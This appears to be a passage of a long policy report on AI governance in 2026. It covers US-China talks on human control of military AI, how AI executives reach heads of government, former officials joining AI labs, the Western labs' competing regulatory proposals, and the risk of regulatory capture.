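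On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to cover testing models before release, keeping humans in control, and a direct way to report serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

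That would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to the rest of warfare. However, no written statement from the meeting includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". Commanders cannot apply a promise made only in a television interview, and neither government has explained what would count as a major operation.

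Officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and it is unclear what came of it. In a column for Caixin published three days earlier, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the two countries should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander make a more modest proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They recommend exchanging technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable models, and leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They also want technical experts to join the senior officials, because the Geneva meeting stalled. Their approach is more likely to survive the rivalry between the two countries because it avoids disputes such as the one over chips. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce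 Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres.

### Xi and the technology companies

In February 2025 Xi met the heads of China's leading private companies in Beijing. They included Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whose model had caused American share prices to fall weeks earlier. Xi told them that it was the right time for private business to show what it could do. But in 2020, days after Ma criticised financial regulators, they had stopped the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and in 2021 Alibaba paid a ¥18.2 billion fine for abusing its market power.

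The state can influence these companies in many ways without passing a law. In 2023, a fund linked to the CAC took a 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Such small holdings usually give the state a say in the business. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems then delayed the model. Alibaba has been a large shareholder in Moonshot. Like its rivals, Moonshot needs to stay on good terms with the regulator that registers its chatbot.

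Chinese officials can insist that AI companies answer their questions. Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how worried they were, and Japanese officials found that some companies would not answer them. A founder in Hangzhou also cannot plausibly threaten to withhold a model from China, as Meta withheld one from Europe. But the Chinese leadership depends on the companies to meet its goals for growth and self-sufficiency, and ambitious founders can leave. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Power over a company also does not give officials the skill to measure what its model can do.

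Xi has little to ask of the American labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in mainland China. The foreign executives who matter to Beijing sell hardware or manufacture goods in China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia visited China several times in 2025 and met the commerce minister. Huang and Elon Musk, whose company Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026 and attended the White House dinner for Xi in September, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Fox News (2026) reported that the heads of many large American companies joined part of the presidents' May meeting.

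Huang had little to offer on these visits because Washington decided which chips Nvidia could sell. China was also cautious about buying them. Its regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible security flaws in one of the company's chips, then discouraged Chinese companies from buying some models. Bessent said in November that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s, the best chip they could buy under licence, as they tried to build their own supply. Unlike governments that bargain for continued access to Claude or GPT, Xi wants China to stop needing American technology.

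### Concern or positioning?

Some of China's safety language is plainly strategic. Its state media attacked the slowdown plan in September, and the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". That suspicion was reasonable, because the plan came with tighter controls on chip exports to China. But praising human control in front of Trump, who rejects almost any limit on the technology, was also convenient for Xi, who could look like the responsible leader without giving anything up. China's proposed organisation would not inspect Chinese labs, and on 3 November Wang reaffirmed support for open AI, which has won Chinese models users around the world.

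However, positioning does not explain why a standards committee began warning Chinese developers about loss of control in 2024, two years before the American labs asked to slow down. A government that only wanted to embarrass Washington would have little reason to put such warnings in technical guidance for its own engineers, or to tell party officials in Chinese that humanity might not survive. The party also works hard to keep control, so it would naturally fear losing it to AI. Both governments worry about misuse by criminals and terrorists, which Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers the most promising subject for early cooperation.

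The concern is probably real, but so far it has placed little burden on Chinese labs. The planned law will show how serious it is. If the law requires labs to check models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and lets officials block publication, it will restrict the openness that Chinese companies rely on to compete with richer American ones.

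## How AI executives reach heads of government, and what each side gets

Xi Jinping can summon the founders of China's AI labs, but leaders in Europe and the rest of Asia mostly deal with executives who could decline an invitation. The executives rarely do, because they want customers, data centre sites and influence over the rules. The two sides meet through seven main channels.

| Channel | Example | What the government gets | What the company gets |
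|---|---|---|---|
| Summit sessions | The lunch at Evian | Rival executives answering in one room | Status, and private meetings on the side |
| Private calls and visits | Burnham's calls in November | Franker answers, perhaps | A hearing with no competitor present |
| Declarations that companies co-sign | The Paris Call | A public promise | Wording it can live with |
| Meetings under a neutral host | The King's gatherings | Contact without a negotiation | Goodwill at little cost |
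| National partnership programmes | OpenAI for Countries | Tools, training and sometimes investment | Users, public contracts and data-centre sites |
| Early access for state testers | Britain's AISI | Evidence that the company has not filtered | Expert testing, and some credibility |
| Permanent offices | Anthropic in Tokyo | Somebody local to question | Early warning of new rules |

### Meetings and declarations

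At a summit session, the host chooses the companies and the subject, and every leader hears the same remarks. The meetings around the session are probably more valuable to the companies. Axios reported that Altman also met many of the leaders one to one at Evian, and that they repeatedly told him they wanted the AI companies as dependable partners.

Private conversations between AI executives and governments leave little public record. The British government published the questions Burnham put to Amodei and Hassabis but not their answers. Hassabis spent months describing his plan for a testing body to the Trump administration, the heads of rival labs and European officials before he published it on 14 July, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Officials who might have to act on the plan therefore heard his case for it before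 outsiders could criticise it. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August, though he still chairs Google DeepMind, and said he would devote more time to policy, The National reported.

Officials and companies negotiate the wording of a joint declaration, and a company that dislikes the result can decline to sign. Drafters who want well-known signatories therefore have a reason to ask for little. Companies risk even less by attending an event with a neutral host, which has no power to regulate them. They can also choose whom to send. Anthropic sent Liam Booth-Smith, its regional policy leader, who had been chief of staff to an earlier prime minister, to the launch of the King's principles in December.

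### Partnership programmes, testing agreements and offices

OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments, in 2025. Eleven countries had joined by January 2026, each on different terms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. Estonia is putting an educational version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools. OpenAI is a partner in data-centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and will be the first customer of both. In South Korea, it was discussing a flood and drought warning system with the state water authority.

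George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the programme, argues that countries leave most of what AI can already do unused. In OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), he wrote that a typical "power user" draws on about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some use three times as much per person as others. These figures cover only OpenAI's product, so a country whose engineers prefer Claude or a Chinese model would appear to lag.

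At the New Delhi summit in February, Osborne warned leaders that countries that did not adopt advanced AI could have weaker economies and lose talented people. Meta.mk, a Macedonian news site citing The Guardian, reported that he described the choice as one between American and Chinese systems. Mark Surman of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, said it was false to assume that other countries could not build their own.

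The programme's agreements can be very loose. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes a non-binding memorandum that OpenAI agreed with Chile in November. It sets no investment and leaves the details for later. OpenAI can also change its mind about larger projects. It paused its British data-centre project in April, and by September Osborne was praising Canada's energy and land, according to *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026). A leader who announces such a deal gets publicity at once, while the company can still build elsewhere.

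Anthropic signed a non-binding memorandum with Britain in February 2025. It covers the use of Claude in public services, help for start-ups and universities, data on AI's economic effects, and research with the AI Security Institute (AISI) on models' capabilities and risks. The science and technology department signed the memorandum and also oversees AISI, so the ministry that must press Anthropic for access to unreleased models is also exploring whether to use its products. This gives ministers some leverage as potential customers, but a dispute with Anthropic could put those plans at risk.

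Testing agreements are narrower. The lab gives a state institute a model before release, and the institute reports what it finds. *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (Settra, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of AISI, has had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. Most European and Asian governments have no comparable agreements and learn about a new model from its maker or an ally.

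AI companies handle most of their routine contact with governments through permanent offices. OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in 2023 and says it had over 100 people there two years later, mainly in research, engineering and sales. Policy staff are a small part of such an office, but they can respond to consultations or request meetings year-round, without waiting for a summit.

### Officials who moved to the labs

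Osborne told an event at Davos that he had asked himself which company was the most interesting in the world, then "went and knocked on the front door" of OpenAI, according to City AM's *George Osborne*. He joined in December 2025, nine years after he left the Treasury. British rules on jobs after office generally apply for two years, so they did not restrict him. City AM also reported that he had given up his role at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. However, London Tech Week's *George Osborne*, a speaker's profile for June 2026, still listed him as chair of Coinbase's global advisory council, as well as chair of the British Museum's trustees.

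Rishi Sunak's case was more sensitive. As prime minister he hosted the Bletchley summit and founded what is now AISI, and in October 2025 he became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted such jobs, thought it reasonable to worry that people would see the Anthropic post as offering "unfair access and influence" within government. But it found no sign that the job was a reward. Sunak had never met Anthropic one to one in office, and the government's agreements with the company came after he left.

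In ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025), the committee set five conditions for the Anthropic post. Sunak must never use privileged information from his time as a minister. The other four ran for two years from his last day in office:

- He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his contacts to help it.
- He could not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts with the British government.
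- He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his work as prime minister.
- He could not initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

Sunak said the role was internal and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. He left office in July 2024, so the four conditions lapsed in July 2026, about nine months after he started the role. But the House of Commons' ban on paid lobbying applies for as long as he is an MP.

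The conditions on contact also covered only the British government. Sunak spoke at the New Delhi summit while they were in force, and urged leaders there to be more active in adopting AI. This is consistent with the letter, whichever capacity he spoke in, because ACOBA's job was to protect the British government.

Booth-Smith left Downing Street in May 2024 and took an external affairs post at Anthropic a year later, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). His job there has focused on external relations ever since. If the usual two-year lobbying ban applied to him, it expired in May 2026, well before he represented the company at Buckingham Palace.

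Matt Clifford followed, joining Anthropic in September 2026. He had drafted Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised both Sunak and Starmer, according to AInauten's *Architect of British government's AI strategy joins Anthropic*, which summarised a Guardian report. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that British start-ups would now have to compete with a well-connected lobbyist who was meant to be their champion.

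ACOBA could advise people but not punish them. It closed on 12 October 2025, days after it finished the Sunak letters, and the Civil Service Commission now advises on jobs for former officials. In February 2026 the Commission set conditions for the government's former chief digital officer, who was joining the advisory board of an AI trade body (Civil Service Commission, *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organsiation Limited*, 2026).

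Britain publishes these letters, which makes its cases easy to find, but people move between government and AI companies in other countries too. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Jade Leung moved in the other direction, from OpenAI to chief technology officer of AISI and then Starmer's adviser on AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) argues that a credible public tester has to hire from the labs because the expertise barely exists anywhere else. Khan would therefore accept these moves but add cooling-off periods and rules that keep people away from decisions about former employers.

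### What the labs asked for

Within six weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of the three leading Western labs each proposed a way to regulate frontier AI. Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal regulator. Amodei modeled his on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground aircraft. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), among others, as a model for international regulation, and his company wrote a separate plan for American law.

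| Question | Hassabis | Altman and OpenAI | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI | Independent evaluators or a government agency |
| Must labs take part? | Not at first, but later as a condition of sale in the US | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Yes |
| Who can stop a release? | The standards body, once its tests are mandatory | Nobody, because the developer decides | A government agency, perhaps only through a court |
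| Who pays for testing? | Mostly the industry | Mainly Congress | The government or a pooled fund, to keep evaluators independent |
| What happens to US state laws? | No proposal | Federal law replaces those on the same risks | They stay unless federal law is at least as strict |
| What about other countries? | They work towards shared standards after the US starts | They join a US-led forum and follow its rules | They adapt the plan to their own powers |

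Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that labs share models up to 30 days before release and that the body coordinate a slowdown if the danger becomes serious enough. He hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026. By December, the companies instead had their accord with Trump, under which each company hires its own auditor.

The plans differ most over the power to block a release. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI evaluates a model and recommends changes, and the developer publishes the findings and its response, then makes the final decision. If CAISI misses a legal deadline because it is short of staff or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan pointed out that the check would be weakest when CAISI had the most work, and suggested a time-limited extension instead.

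In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this as a power to block from the first day. The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It lists blocking as one of several options, says governments could begin with something lighter, and suggests that an agency might have to go to court first. The June order, which gave the company no reasons and no hearing, would have made those safeguards even more attractive to it, but Anthropic had published them two days earlier.

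Neither company's plan would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach a month later. OpenAI proposed mandatory reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", but the model behind most of the attack was unreleased. Anthropic's definition focuses on stolen or altered weights, catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries, and models that deceive their developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The breach might not fit any of these. Anthropic's plan would at least require labs to publish an assessment of their riskier internal models every six months, and OpenAI's would have outside assessors examine powerful models in internal use.

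All three executives want the United States to go first. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's policy chief, presents American state and federal rules as the groundwork for a global framework led by Washington. Altman's 1 July article in the Financial Times proposed a forum that would set standards and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would appeal to European and Asian leaders because written conditions for access are better than a letter from the Commerce Department on a Friday evening. But the United States, which cut off access in June, would lead it.

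Any of these bodies would also have trouble inspecting AI labs. SiliconANGLE noted that inspectors can visit an aircraft factory or an enrichment plant, but outsiders see very little of what happens when a lab trains a model in a data centre. American agencies could at least demand entry, but foreign governments would have to trust what the Americans told them or send inspectors of their own.

OpenAI also proposed that American federal agencies refuse any frontier model that has not been through a recognised safety evaluation. Other governments could adopt the same rule without waiting for Washington. A European ministry, for example, could put it in its contracts now, provided it could name an evaluation it trusted.

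### What lobbying records measure

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions sign a transparency register, where they estimate their spending, and the European Commission publishes records of its senior officials' meetings with them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, used these records in *Byte by Byte* (2023), a report on how large technology companies influenced the AI Act. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. In October 2025 the same group and LobbyControl, a German organisation, put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, a third more than in 2023. Meta spent the most, €10 million.

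These figures show who met the officials, but not what the officials did as a result. The spending covers lobbying on everything from app stores to data protection, and companies estimate it themselves. The register also leaves out meetings in Paris, Berlin and Rome, where national governments decide how to vote in Brussels, and Japan, South Korea and India have no comparable register. Neither Altman's private meetings at Evian nor Osborne's contacts would show up as spending. Stricter American records show that OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, which is still small for a company whose executives regularly meet presidents and prime ministers.

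Better evidence comes from comparing what a company requested with the text that followed. In 2023 TIME magazine obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, arguing that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. An early draft of the AI Act had suggested that they might be. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped that suggestion, as OpenAI had wanted, but added separate duties for the makers of such models. Those duties became the systemic-risk rules that the Commission now enforces. TIME could not show that the paper caused the change, because other companies and some governments wanted it too.

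Japan's outline of 18 November is a similar case. It left out testing before release, as Google had asked a week earlier, but the government had preferred light rules for years.

In the United States, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This is probably due both to lobbying and to legislators preferring duties they know companies can meet. Anthropic says it helped pass the California law, SB 53. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the same law during the debate, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). By June 2026 OpenAI was recommending SB 53 as a basis for a federal law that would override state laws.

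### Information and capture

Governments cannot stop listening to the labs, because evaluating a frontier model requires access to it, up-to-date methods and people who know how to apply them. Khan observes that the American government has none of these without the developers' help. Most European and Asian governments are even less equipped. Amodei similarly argues that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws until the risks became clearer.

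Relying on the labs risks regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a way that industry exerts influence, more than named direct advocacy. These are opinions, but they fit the events of 2026 fairly well. All three lab chiefs put the same few catastrophic risks at the centre of their plans. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, which are the harms that cost a company money every day to prevent.

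Technical standards may matter more than the law. OpenAI proposes that CAISI write the tests for dangerous capabilities with the developers, using the developers' own measurements. Khan objects that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could rest on a test that the industry had largely written. The body Hassabis proposes would start the same way, though he wants it to develop its own secret tests later. Anthropic addresses the problem most directly by suggesting that evaluators be assigned to labs at random in high-stakes cases, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

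Capture could also keep newcomers out. Axios noted that the three labs already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, which a smaller company would find much harder. All three plans exempt small developers to some extent, and Anthropic's applies only above $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. These exemptions protect start-ups while they are small, but a company like Mistral would bear the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete.

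Altman acknowledged the problem at Evian when he told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to labs like his, and added, "No single lab should be making the decisions." But OpenAI's own blueprint, published 15 days earlier, leaves the decision to release a model with the lab that built it, and this is the critics' best answer to him. Altman could reply that the blueprint adds public findings and legal liability, and that giving a government the power to block new technology has its own dangers. Disclosure and liability are reasonable tools for most harms, but they work badly for the catastrophes that he and the other executives describe, because a court can act only after one has happened.

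Others objected to who would be in charge. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and her co-writers thought Altman's forum better than every country improvising alone, but they wanted an international agency because they considered the technology too important to leave to "a handful of companies or a small number of powerful states" (Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* advised the G7 to take up the executives' offer on standards, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and could enforce the results.

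Leaders can protect themselves to some extent by hearing from rival executives. Amodei and Altman disagree about whether a government should be able to block a model's release, so a prime minister will learn more by talking to both than to only one. This doesn't help where the labs agree, as they do about American leadership. On those points, a government needs its own people who can test a model and interpret the results.

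Khan thinks it is more feasible than it sounds for a state to test frontier models itself, because only about five labs make them. The state would then not need to build a private industry of certified assessors paid by the labs. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Britain already spends roughly $80 million a year on AISI. Several European and Asian governments could afford similar spending. They would still need the labs to hand over models before release, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.
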